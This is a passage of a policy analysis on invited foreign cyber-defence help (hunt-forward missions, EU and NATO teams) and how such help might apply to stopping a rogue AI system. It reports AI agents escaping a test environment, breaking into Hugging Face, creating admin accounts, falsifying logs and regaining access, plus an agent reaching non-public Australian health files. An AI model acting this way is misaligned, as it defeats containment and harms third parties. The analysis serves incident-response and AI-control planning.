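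Some of the most successful missions may be missing too. Hartman's most detailed account of catching an intruder describes the hunt for Russian intelligence after the SolarWinds affair, in a European country he would not name. Nobody can calculate from the announced missions how often a hunt finds an intruder, but Cyber Command could publish that figure without identifying any host.

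## How do other countries and alliances arrange invited help?

Britain copied hunt-forward operations from the United States and still uses the American name for them. The European Union and NATO have set up standing arrangements that fix in advance the terms for requesting and giving help. These should save time in an attack, though there is little public evidence that they have.

### Britain's hunt forces

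Lieutenant General Tom Copinger-Symes, then deputy commander of the UK's Strategic Command, confirmed the British missions in September 2023. In The Record's *British Army general says UK now conducting 'hunt forward' operations*, he said Britain had kept the term "hunt forward" because it was learning from the Americans. He also said that helping partners secure their networks "starts to blur the boundaries between offense and defense". US Cyber Command calls its own missions "strictly defensive", so a host country's lawyers might want to ask what he meant.

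Major General Mike Fayers gave more detail in an interview with the Times. *Σε επιφυλακή για κυβερνοπόλεμο η Μεγάλη Βρετανία* (2026), a report in the Greek newspaper Ta Nea, dates the interview to 8 November 2026. Fayers commands the Defence Cyber and Electromagnetic Force, which the UK set up in 2025 and has more than 700 military and civilian staff. ITPro reported that his "hunt forces" travel to countries in Europe and Asia, only with the host country's agreement. The operations often need approval from the defence secretary, Wes Streeting.

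"Often" implies that some missions go ahead without Streeting's personal approval, though Fayers did not say which. In the United States, the CNMF commander approves each mission. A minister's approval makes an elected politician answerable for sending the team, but it does little for the host, which still needs its own limits on what the visitors may do.

Fayers said his teams look for adversaries "in places where they prepare before they target UK military systems", so British teams choose their destinations for much the same reason as American ones. Ta Nea reports that the Ministry of Defence recorded 90,000 attacks from state-linked sources in two years, twice as many as in the previous two years.

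Press accounts differ on what the teams do when they find an intruder. LBC's *Specialist military 'hunt forces' to be sent overseas* says they aim to disrupt enemy hackers, but the remarks it quotes from Fayers are only about hunting.

In *Integrating Hunt Forward Operations for Enhanced UK Cyber Campaigning*, an essay for the London defence institute RUSI, Tacita McCoy-Parkhill proposed adding offensive planners to British hunt teams. They could prepare an attack but would need further approval to carry it out. She wrote that British missions have been limited so far because the armed forces struggle to recruit and keep experienced staff.

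McCoy-Parkhill recognised that a government that agrees to host a defensive hunt has not also agreed to let its networks be used to launch attacks. She wants Britain to negotiate a formal consent framework with its hosts. It would set out which data British planners may use for offensive operations, whether they may use machines in the host's territory to reach other networks, and when the host would learn of an attack that resulted from the hunt.

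This is one researcher's proposal, not government policy. If Britain adopted it, hosts would have more reason to fear that a defensive visit was reconnaissance for something else, although they would at least know about it in advance. Any host could usefully ask a visiting team, including an American one, the same questions.

### Canada in Latvia, and Australia in the Pacific

McCoy-Parkhill advised Britain to pick a few partners and return to them often, as Canada has done in Latvia. Canada has also led NATO's multinational force there since 2017. The two governments had therefore dealt for years with the legal position of visiting Canadian troops, which probably left them less to negotiate when Canada sent cyber specialists.

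Canadians also took part in the American hunt in Latvia that Cyber Command announced in 2023. A joint mission like this needs the host's consent to each sending state. If Latvia lets the Canadians copy a suspicious file, they can't assume they may pass it to the Americans, so the terms should cover sharing between the visitors. In principle, each team could also notice if the other strayed outside the agreed networks. But Canada and the United States share intelligence so closely that this would not reassure a wary host much.

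Australia's foreign ministry runs civilian Cyber RAPID teams that help Pacific island governments when they ask for support after a cyber incident. These teams are more like the FBI and French specialists who went to Montenegro in 2022 than like a hunt-forward team, because the host already knows something is wrong when they arrive.

### The EU's rapid response teams

The EU's Cyber Rapid Response Teams are probably the closest multinational equivalent of a hunt-forward team. Lithuania coordinates the project under PESCO, a framework in which EU members develop military capabilities together. In early 2022 a typical team had 8 to 12 experts from six countries, according to the European Defence Agency's *Activation of first capability developed under PESCO points to strength of cooperation* (2022). The project has since grown to 12 countries and teams of 20 to 22, according to PESCO's *Cyber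 Rapid Response Teams and Mutual Assistance in Cyber Security* (2025).

A government asks for a team, and the contributing countries decide together whether to send one. These countries have a memorandum of understanding, which new members join by signing a short note. The teams have supported two countries outside the project, Ukraine and Moldova. Those two would presumably still have to agree on the networks, data handling and the visitors' legal status, as any host of an American team does.

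Ukraine's request led to the first activation. On 22 February 2022, two days before the invasion, the project's council confirmed that it would activate the teams for Ukraine, according to the Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence. Lithuania's vice-minister, Margiris Abukevičius, said the contributors were still deciding how many experts to send and were "considering" a deployment.

PESCO's *Cyber Rapid Response Teams and Mutual Assistance in Cyber Security* (2024), a leaflet published two years later, states that the team was ready to deploy in less than 24 hours but does not list an arrival in Ukraine. It lists the teams as "activated and deployed" in Moldova and Mozambique, so the different wording for Ukraine suggests that the experts never travelled there. The invasion would explain why they did not go, and they may have helped remotely instead.

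Moldova received teams in November 2022 and in May and October 2024 to assess vulnerabilities, which is planned work rather than an emergency response. The Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence reported that the contributing countries had endorsed support for Moldova beforehand at a meeting in Vilnius. The leaflets give the months of these visits but no findings, so they reveal even less about results than Cyber Command's announcements.

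The team that went to Mozambique in March 2023 supported an EU military training mission there. If it worked only on the mission's computers, the EU was in effect helping itself, and Mozambique's consent would have mattered mainly for the team's presence in the country.

### The EU Cybersecurity Reserve

The EU also has private security firms on call through the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, which the *Cyber Solidarity Act* (2025) set up. The EU vets and contracts these firms in advance. The European Commission has overall responsibility for the reserve, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs it. The budget is €36 million from 2025 to 2027, according to ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Reserve* (2025).

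Member states' cyber crisis authorities and incident response teams may request help from the Reserve, and CERT-EU, the team that protects the EU's own institutions, may too. A country outside the EU may request help if the terms on which it joined the Digital Europe Programme, the EU technology fund that pays for the Reserve, include this service. The act lets the Commission and ENISA resell or donate services to these countries, so the help may not always be free.

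The requesting authority must first take all appropriate measures of its own. Its request must describe the organisation affected, the likely impact, the help it wants and what it has already done about the incident. A member state or CERT-EU must receive a reply "no later than 48 hours from the submission of the request".

The 48-hour deadline is for an answer, and help may take longer to arrive. The act requires companies to be able to start "within a short timeframe" but doesn't specify how long that is. Countries outside the EU don't get the 48-hour guarantee and are entitled only to a reply "without undue delay".

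A country outside the EU also has to qualify well before it is attacked. Within three months of concluding its agreement with the EU, it must give the Commission information about its cyber defences, then update that information at least once a year. The Commission checks whether the country has prepared adequately and whether helping it fits EU foreign policy. The Council, made up of ministers from member governments, may then authorise support for up to a year, normally within eight weeks of the Commission's proposal.

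The Council can withdraw its authorisation, and the Reserve may support the country only while the authorisation is in force. A host outside the EU could therefore lose its responders in the middle of an incident because its relations with the EU had deteriorated. If the Council limits how long support can last, the limit must be at least 75 days per request.

Ukraine gained its place in the EU's Cybersecurity Reserve on 15 June 2026, about 16 months after the act came into force, according to Telecompaper's *EU includes Ukraine in Cybersecurity Reserve*. For Ukraine to keep its place, the Council must renew the authorisation by summer 2027.

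#### What the private responders may do

Companies in the Reserve help organisations in critical sectors respond to a serious incident and begin to recover from it. A hunt-forward team usually starts earlier, when nobody yet knows whether there is an intruder. A government that only suspects a spy in its foreign ministry's network may have no incident to report. One of the act's tests for an outside country is whether the disruption "exceeds the capacity" of that country to respond, and a spy copying email disrupts very little. The government could still try to argue that the theft was a "significant" incident, which the act also covers.

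If the days a company has set aside for emergencies go unused, the EU can convert them into preparedness work. The act gives exercises and training as examples, which are useful but a poor substitute for searching a live network.

Each job needs an agreement between the company and the authority that asked for help. The organisation whose network is affected may also sign. This is sensible when that organisation is a state electricity company or a private hospital, but the act does not require it. ENISA writes the templates, and every agreement must cover liability. The Commission, ENISA and the requesting authority bear no contractual liability for damage to third parties, so anyone harmed by a botched repair would probably have to pursue the company.

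The act also addresses the worry that responders might be spies. Companies must protect the evidence, findings and reports from each job, and their staff need security clearance where a member state requires it. Everyone involved may use and share information only as far as their role under the act requires. A firm based in the EU but controlled from outside it may take part only if the necessary skills might otherwise be unavailable and the security risk is proportionate. These rules can't stop a dishonest employee from copying a file, but a host can read them before it asks for help.

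### Moldova asks for help in 2025 and 2026

Moldova was supposed to be the Reserve's first test. It became eligible by signing an agreement with the EU in May 2025. Two months later, Playtech's *UE trimite ajutor Moldovei pentru a se apăra de atacurile cibernetice*, citing Politico, reported a plan to send responders before the parliamentary election that September. But in August, GIT Sicherheit (2025) reported that the EU did not expect the Reserve to be fully operational until the end of the year. It is unclear whether any responders went to Moldova for the election.

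According to the government's preliminary figures, attackers targeted about a million Moldovan identity numbers between 19 and 23 October 2026 and extracted at least one piece of personal data for about 750,000 of them. The authorities stopped the extraction on 23 October, ordered checks on 82 digital services and disconnected 30 as a precaution. They blocked further attempts on 25 and 27 October.

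Prime Minister Vasile Tofan then said publicly that Moldova had asked foreign partners for help (PRO TV Chișinău, *Moldova a cerut ajutorul partenerilor externi pentru a face față atacurilor cibernetice*). He had asked Estonia for expertise and had asked other partners for access to non-public advanced AI models to help find vulnerabilities. He told Euronews (2026) that he suspected a foreign state and that the list of suspects was "not very long".

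Tofan's reported remarks don't mention the Reserve. Moldova may have used it quietly, or the Council's authorisation may not have been in force. He may also have found it simpler to ask Estonia directly. Estonia has skilled people and experience hosting a foreign team, having invited the Americans in 2020. The Reserve provides responders' time, so it may not have been able to help a government that wanted access to a particular AI model.

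The EU act provides grants for technical help only between the governments of member states, so Estonia could not use them to help Moldova.

The case also shows why a request to the Reserve may be difficult to complete during an attack. The request has to describe the incident's likely impact, which the government may not know yet. About two weeks later, PRO TV Chișinău's *Wi-Fi gratuit în cel puțin 30 de localități și infrastructură digitală securizată* put the number of people affected at 450,000. People's records may have been counted differently in the two figures, or the first estimate may have been too high.

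### NATO's support teams

NATO created counter-hybrid support teams in 2018. Their work is broader than network defence because hybrid attacks combine methods such as hacking, disinformation and cuts to energy supplies. NATO sent the first team to Montenegro in 2019. Days after the American hunt team arrived there, Stars and Stripes reported that the NATO team was due "in the near future".

The two visits show that a host can divide the work between foreign teams. Cyber Command's team searched for intruders on agreed networks, while NATO's could help the government prepare for the wider campaign around its election. But the host has to manage both teams and should decide whether they may share what they learn.

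At their Vilnius summit in July 2023, NATO leaders launched a Virtual Cyber Incident Support Capability to help allies deal with serious attacks. Remote help avoids most of the questions about uniforms, customs and criminal jurisdiction. The host still has to decide which records and files to send, and some problems require someone on site. NATO does not appear to have published a guaranteed response time for either of its services.

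### Have standing arrangements been faster?

A fair test would compare the time between a host's request and the start of useful work on its network. For most cases, one or both dates are missing.

| Case | Arrangement | What is public about the timing | Team on site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montenegro, 2019 | NATO counter-hybrid team | No date for the request | Yes |
| Ukraine, late 2021 | Single US mission, after three earlier ones | The two sides agreed the scope in 30 days | Yes, from early December |
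| Ukraine, February 2022 | EU rapid response team | Ready to leave in under 24 hours | No arrival recorded |
| Albania, autumn 2022 | Single US mission | Team arrived within a few weeks of the second attack | Yes |
| Moldova, 2022 and 2024 | EU rapid response teams | Contributing countries endorsed support beforehand | Yes |
| Moldova, October 2026 | Direct requests to Estonia and others | Public appeal within days of the attack | Not announced |

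The EU team's 24 hours and the Americans' 30 days measure different things. The EU had a team ready to leave within a day, but it apparently did not go. The Americans spent 30 days agreeing what they would do, and then a team went to Kyiv and started work.

The American mission also had some of the advantages of a standing arrangement, because the two sides could build on three earlier visits. This suggests that agreeing terms early saves time, whether the host joins an EU mechanism or repeatedly invites the same team.

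A standing arrangement can also be slower than a direct request if the host lets it lapse. If an outside country asks for the Reserve's help a week after the country's authorisation expires, the Council normally has up to eight weeks to decide on a renewal, even if the Commission proposes one that day. That is nearly twice as long as Ukraine and Cyber Command needed in 2021, so the country would do better to ask a friendly government directly.

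Standing arrangements have so far got people ready faster, but no public case shows that they get help onto an affected network faster. The Commission's evaluation of the EU act could soon provide evidence, since it is required by 5 February 2027 and must consider the average time taken to respond to requests. It would be more useful if it also recorded when responders began work.

None of these arrangements is fast enough to stop an attack at its start. Fayers said defenders used to have a few days to fix a newly exploited weakness and now have minutes. A team that arrives the next morning can still find the intruder and help restore the systems, but local staff have to respond on their own until then.

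### Control, openness and political cost

A host has more freedom to set terms when it issues a single invitation than when it joins a standing arrangement. It can pick the visitors, exclude a sensitive ministry and set new rules for each mission. Under a standing arrangement, it accepts rules and templates that others wrote. However, a small government may get better terms from an ENISA template than it could negotiate alone with Cyber Command.

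Joining a scheme in advance does not give responders permission to enter a country's networks. Ukraine's place in the Reserve lets it ask for help, but does not authorise any company to start searching a Ukrainian network. The host keeps control over each visit as long as it requests each one separately. It would give up much more control if it agreed that responders could enter automatically whenever an attack passed some threshold.

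The EU act is also more open than the American system. Its public text sets out who may ask for help, who decides and how responders must treat information. A host has to report on the help and its results within two months, and the Commission passes reports from non-EU countries to the Council. Those reports don't have to be public, so a Moldovan citizen might still learn nothing about what a company found. But 27 governments would have some account of it, which is a stronger check than a secret mission where only the two parties have a record.

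The extra scrutiny also makes requests less private. When a country outside the EU asks for help, the Commission must tell the Council immediately, so a government that wants to hide a humiliating break-in may prefer to ask Britain or the United States privately.

The political risk of inviting help depends partly on who provides it. Private responders from the EU may cause less trouble at home than American soldiers, and Japan chose commercial firms for much the same reason when it kept Cyber Command off its defence networks. Membership of a scheme also makes a request for help look routine. But an outside country must apply publicly to join, and a neighbour such as Russia may object to the application as much as it would to a visit. A single secret mission avoids that objection unless it is leaked to the press.

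## When might a state need foreign help against an AI system on its territory?

A government might want foreign help if an AI system is causing harm from computers in its country and nobody there knows how to stop it. The system might be acting outside its operators' control, or criminals or another state might be using it in an attack. Either way, it depends on AI infrastructure, meaning data centres, chips, cloud accounts, networks and stored model files.

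Suppose criminals steal an AI model, rent servers in a small country under a false company name and use the model to break into hospitals abroad. The data centre's owner can see that a customer is using a lot of computing power, but may not know what the customer is running. The police can order the owner to switch the servers off, but they can't tell whether the criminals have copied the model to another data centre. The people who know most about the attack, including the engineers who built the model and the hospitals' investigators, are all abroad.

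The government of the state where the hospitals are can disconnect them, but it can't authorise anyone to switch off servers in another state. A hunt on a hospital's network might reveal where the attack is coming from, but it wouldn't stop the model running on those servers.

No publicly known event fits this whole description, but two incidents in 2026 fit parts of it. Both involved AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT.

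### The break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The agents escaped, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report described the attack as a by-product of the agents' attempts to solve the tests, since they were looking for the answers online. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model used only internally.

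Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, largely with its own AI tools. It announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the attack from start to finish (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). OpenAI did not yet know that the agents were its own. It contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

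On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. They told Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, this was how OpenAI found out that it was responsible.

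Hugging Face dealt with the intrusion on its own systems, and OpenAI stopped the agents at their source. OpenAI's staff halted the tests, removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and began rebuilding the affected computers. By 23 July they had reported shutting down all work with that family of models. They then found another version of the model and shut it down on 29 July.

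OpenAI could have acted sooner. On 27 June, responders linked suspicious activity to the same kind of test, but the on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop it. In early July, the company found that someone had taken control of a shared software service. The company took the service offline and resumed testing two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several such warning signs.

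The break-in became public on 16 July, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed its own part in it on 21 July. It is unclear whether either company told US officials earlier. No foreign state team appears to have taken part. OpenAI named three outside helpers, all private: the security company CrowdStrike and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research.

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their review therefore covers the attack but not the later containment. CrowdStrike checked some of OpenAI's main findings, but the detailed public account of how OpenAI stopped its agents comes from the company itself.

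### The Australian portal, June 2026

OpenAI took much longer to notice the other incident. On 19 June an agent researching medical spending reached non-public files on an Australian government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing old test and training runs, according to a timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) drawn from documents later tabled in parliament.

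OpenAI told the Australian government about the breach on 10 September, almost twelve weeks after it happened and at least 29 days after OpenAI's own staff learned of it. The company emailed an inbox where the public reports security problems. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, saw the email about 36 hours later. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive about a week before the email arrived, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

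Nobody seems to have stopped the agent while it was on the portal. OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of continuing access or of the agent reading patients' records. Services Australia's own staff confirmed the weakness and worked on closing it, apparently without help from any foreign state team. OpenAI offered to brief them and provide evidence.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also look at why government systems had failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). A good hunt team, Australian or foreign, might have found traces of the agent in July, but it could not have stopped other OpenAI agents from doing the same elsewhere, because OpenAI controlled the machines they ran on.

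The United States and Australia both have many skilled defenders, so neither incident shows what would happen in a state without them. OpenAI could also end the activity once it understood what was happening. A government would have a much harder problem if the model were running on servers its developer didn't control, as in the example of the stolen model.

### What responders could do

Responders first have to find the computers running the model. The victim's records may contain the internet address that an attack came from, and a data centre can match the address to a customer. But the address may belong to another victim. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face through someone else's storage account and a program on a third company's cloud. Responders may have to trace an attack like this through several companies, and perhaps several countries, before they reach the right computers.

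Investigators should preserve evidence before switching anything off, because data held only in a computer's working memory disappears when it loses power. They should also collect records from machines that the AI system couldn't reach, since it may have altered the records on those it could. Nearly 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

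Revoking an account or a stolen credential is usually quick, and the owner can issue a new one if the revocation was a mistake. Finding them all is difficult. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind. Each service's operator has to cancel the credentials for that service, so a single incident may require help from many companies.

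Isolating a network leaves its computers running but blocks their connections to the outside. A data centre can do this to a single customer. OpenAI initially blocked all outgoing connections from its own research environment. The AI system can no longer attack anyone through the blocked connections, and investigators have time to examine it. The disruption depends on what else uses the network. A hospital booking service on the same connection would go down too.

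Halting a computing job is more precise. A job is a program scheduled to run on a particular set of machines, and the data centre or the customer can stop it without affecting other jobs. A developer can stop jobs on its own systems, but it may have no way to stop a stolen copy of its model that someone else is running, even if it knows the model better than anyone.

Cutting the power requires no understanding of the software, but it stops every other customer's work. Backup batteries and generators may keep the machines running unless the operator shuts those down too. A copy saved on disk survives and can start again when the power returns.

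Responders therefore need to search for copies even after they stop seeing activity. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with suitable computers and the file containing those weights can run the model. A search for the file's fingerprint will miss an altered copy, which the developer is best placed to recognise. Even OpenAI, searching its own systems, needed six more days to find and shut down a version it had missed.

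The table lists who could probably take each step, inferred from who controls each system. A host state's law might give these bodies more or less power.

| Response | Data-centre operator | Developer | Host state | Foreign team, if invited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find affected machines | Match addresses to customers | Recognise its model's typical behaviour | Demand records from several companies | Compare traces with attacks in other countries |
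| Preserve evidence | Copy disks, memory and logs | Save records from its own service | Order companies to keep records | Help with copying and analysis |
| Revoke accounts | Suspend its customers' accounts | Cancel access to its own service | Cancel government accounts; order other cancellations | Identify accounts that need cancelling |
| Isolate networks | Disconnect one customer or a whole site | Disconnect its own systems | Order telephone and internet companies to block traffic | Advise on what to block |
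| Halt computing jobs | Stop jobs on its machines | Stop jobs it runs itself | Order the operator to stop them | Identify the right jobs |
| Cut power | Shut down supply and backups | Only at sites it runs | Order the operator or electricity company to act | Advise on timing and evidence |
| Search for copies | Search storage it can lawfully read | Supply fingerprints and search its own storage | Order searches at several sites | Search agreed systems; share findings abroad |

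A foreign team would contribute mostly knowledge, because companies and authorities in the host state already have the means to shut the AI system down. If the operator refused to cooperate or had lost control of its own systems, the host might want the team to carry out part of the shutdown. The host would then have to give the team much more access than a hunt-forward team is supposed to need.

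The most useful foreign help for a small state might be a visiting engineer from the company that built the model. The engineer could say which files matter and how the model usually behaves, but would have a commercial interest in how the incident looked. A government team would have different interests, as hosts of hunt-forward missions already know.

### What researchers have proposed

Most proposals for AI emergencies deal with what companies and national governments should prepare. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the US research institute RAND (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, July 2025), found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. OpenAI's decision in June 2026 to let a suspicious test continue illustrates this problem.

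Somani and colleagues recommended that companies write and rehearse procedures for escalating an incident, and that governments consider requiring them to report serious ones. They also wanted governments to share more information, including about who has large amounts of computing power. This would help a host state because it can't invite anyone to search a data centre it doesn't know about. Somani and colleagues warned that containment might fail if an AI system had gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed.

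Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, gave a more detailed plan that divides the response into containment and neutralisation. Containment stops the system from operating freely by denying it what it needs to run, such as data centres, networks and electricity. Neutralisation removes the threat before responders lift the containment, because a dormant copy could otherwise start the incident again.

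His plan treats accidents differently from deliberate resistance. If many agents interact in harmful ways that nobody intended, automatic circuit-breakers can cut the connections between them, much as a stock exchange halts trading in a crash. If an AI system is working against the people trying to contain it, officials escalate, starting with monitoring and isolating particular machines. At the most extreme level, they shut down power and other critical infrastructure and accept catastrophic damage to prevent something worse.

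The Hugging Face attack partly fits both categories. The agents coordinated in a way OpenAI had not intended, which resembles an accident, but they also defeated controls meant to contain them. By Gruetzemacher's definition it wasn't a loss of control, since he reserved the term for cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. OpenAI regained control within days using measures from the mild end of his scale.

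Gruetzemacher left international politics out of his plan, but wrote that a response would need either coordination between states or "unilateral violations of other nations' sovereignty". An invitation is one way to coordinate, but he didn't work out how a state would issue one or what a visiting team would do.

Another RAND researcher, Vermeer, looked at what the United States could do alone, on short notice and with worldwide reach. The options included shutting down the internet and setting off a nuclear explosion at high altitude to create an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics. He found significant limitations and risks in all of them. His paper excluded local measures, so it didn't compare these options with asking one government for permission to search one data centre. A state is far more likely to agree to a search than to a nuclear explosion above its territory, so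 that comparison would be worth making.

RAND also ran an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that the participants needed to know who or what was behind the attack before they could shape an international response. The same need arose in July 2026, when Hugging Face knew that it was dealing with AI agents four days before OpenAI established whose they were. If a company has lost control of its agents, the quickest remedy may be to call its security team, but if a hostile state is directing them, that call may achieve nothing and the victim's government may be considering retaliation.

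### What governments have agreed

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House announced the agreement on 25 September, and China's State Council confirmed it the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. The main difference is that the American one uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to hold talks on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next round due by November.

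Neither statement gives a threshold for raising an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country, which would cover a breach like the one in Australia. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. That would probably exclude a breach like the Australian one.

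Triolo also pointed out that each government would first need to require its AI companies to report serious incidents. Washington could not have warned Beijing in July about an agent that OpenAI did not discover until August. He thought the channel would need its own technical staff.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China should each be able to promptly warn the other about a serious incident involving its own models. By 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It is unclear whether the November round of talks took place.

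Trump and Xi Jinping did meet in Shenzhen that month. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said on 20 November that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The agreement concerns how each country uses its own AI systems and doesn't provide for either to help the other stop one.

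The channel may not last. American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but that arrangement did not continue after the US administration changed, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Even a working channel would only carry warnings. If China warned the United States about an AI system running in a third country, that country would still have to decide whether to act and whom to let in.

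Australia has focused on getting warnings sooner. Its government accepted all 18 recommendations from a review of the Medicare breach, including mandatory reporting of AI incidents within a fixed time, HeadTopics reported. It also plans a new regulator and is considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent an AI system from causing certain harms. The length of the reporting period was still unclear when Albanese announced the plans. The period would start only when a company discovered a breach, so the rule would not have shortened the weeks before OpenAI noticed the Medicare breach.

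No government appears to have publicly invited a foreign state team to act against an AI system. Moldova's appeal to its partners in October 2026 came closest, but Moldova wanted AI models for its own defence, not help stopping one. The EU's and NATO's standing arrangements for cyberattacks might cover a victim's network whether a person or an AI agent had broken in, but none is known to have sent a team to a data centre to shut down a model.

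## How much of the hunt-forward model would work against an AI system?

The hunt-forward model would probably work well for finding an AI agent that has broken into a government's networks. It would work less well for stopping an AI system in a commercial data centre, because a company owns the machines and someone would have to do more than observe. Both judgements are inferences from cyber missions.

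Nobody appears to have publicly proposed extending hunt-forward operations to AI systems, or to have criticised the idea. The closest proposal is in *After Mythos*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), which wants the NSA to offer threat detection to AI developers and data centres that volunteer for it. As in a hunt-forward operation, the network's owner would have to agree. But the plan is for American agencies and their industry partners, and the NSA would presumably look for people trying to steal a model, not for a model that was out of control.

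### Finding an agent on government networks

An AI agent that breaks into a ministry leaves many of the same traces as a human intruder, because it also has to log in, run commands and connect to other machines. OpenAI's agents stole credentials and created administrator accounts in July 2026, and threat hunters already look for both.

The host country's invitation would hardly need to change. In 2022, Lithuania let an American team search its defence systems and foreign ministry for three months. U.S. Cyber Command said the team was looking for "malicious cyber activity", which covers activity by an AI agent as well as by a person.

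Some of the work would be harder. If a ministry uses its own AI agents, they will log in at night and open hundreds of files, so behaviour that used to look suspicious becomes routine. The host would have to give the team a list of its agents and their accounts. File fingerprints may also be less useful, since an attacking agent that writes its own tools can write a different one for each machine.

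The biggest difference is speed. A three-month hunt suits a spy who plans to stay in a network for years, but the break-in at Hugging Face lasted three days. Against an agent that fast, a visiting team could do little more than find out what it had done and whether it had left itself a way back in.

### Inside a commercial data centre

A government can open its own ministry's network to foreigners, but it can open a company's data centre to them only if the company agrees or the law lets the government require it. It may also have to deal with several companies. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) lists six places where someone could halt a running AI agent: the model, the agent's connections to other services, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the processors and the power supply. Different firms typically control these, and a halt at one may leave the activity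 running at another. If the operator shuts down the agent's program, for example, other people can still use the model.

An AI model's weights are also more sensitive than the malware that hosts usually share. They are the developer's most valuable trade secret, and they fit on a few disks.

A shutdown may harm unrelated customers, such as a hospital or a bank that rents machines in the same building. Even a narrow order can have wide effects. On 12 June 2026 the US government told the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, Perez recounts, and full service did not return until 1 July. That order didn't concern a rogue system, but responders who can't tell one customer's computing jobs from another's would similarly have to choose between stopping unrelated jobs and leaving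 the AI system running.

Finally, copies may be running in other countries, where the host's consent has no effect. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutting down an AI system confined to data centres as relatively straightforward, technically, but leaves open whether anyone could shut down one that had spread widely across personal computers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes between stopping one component and stopping the whole process. A fully successful mission in one country might stop only a component, and every other country with a copy would have to issue its own invitation.

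In the table, the middle column rests on public accounts of cyber missions, and the right-hand column is inference.

| Feature | Evidence from cyber missions | Fit with an AI system in a data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation | The host requests the mission, according to U.S. Cyber Command | Good, but the data centre's owner must also agree or obey an order |
| Named networks | Hosts choose and sometimes rank them | Partial, because a customer can move a computing job to another site in minutes |
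| Joint teams | Americans and Ukrainians worked side by side, according to the Cyber National Mission Force | Good, if the operator's and developer's engineers join in |
| Host-run remediation | The host makes the changes, by most accounts | Good, as long as the operator cooperates and still controls its machines |
| Control of data | Malware leaves with the host's permission | Poor without new rules for model files and other customers' data |
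| Secrecy | Many hosts stay unnamed | Poor, except in the first hours |
| Time to agree | 30 days for Ukraine, usually months | Poor, unless the two states agree terms beforehand |

Hunt-forward secrecy is poorly suited to an AI system that is attacking hospitals. A hunt team can learn from quietly watching a spy for weeks, but this system does more damage every hour that responders watch it. Secrecy would also be hard to keep because customers will notice an outage, and other governments need to know that copies of the system may be on their networks. Responders should still keep their plans off any network the system can read until they have isolated it.

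### A warning from another country

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on a Monday a developer in state B finds a copy of its model running in a commercial data centre in state A. Nobody controls the copy, and it is breaking into companies' networks. The developer warns A's government, which has police and courts but few people who understand AI systems. The times that follow are invented unless a source is cited.

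Even assuming a warning is optimistic. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI publicly identified its agents five days after the victim disclosed the attack. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) uses the case to argue for better rules on sharing such information.

#### With no agreement in place

If A and B have never discussed this kind of help, they have to negotiate an invitation while the system is running. The shortest known negotiation of this kind is the 30 days that The Record reported for Ukraine. On that timetable, A and B would agree the scope about 30 days after the warning. One member of the Ukraine team recalled in Proto Thema's *Inside a US military cyber team's defence of Ukraine* (2022) that the rest of the team reached Kyiv within a week of its leader reporting that she needed to stay. B's full team would therefore be ready to start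 on about day 37.

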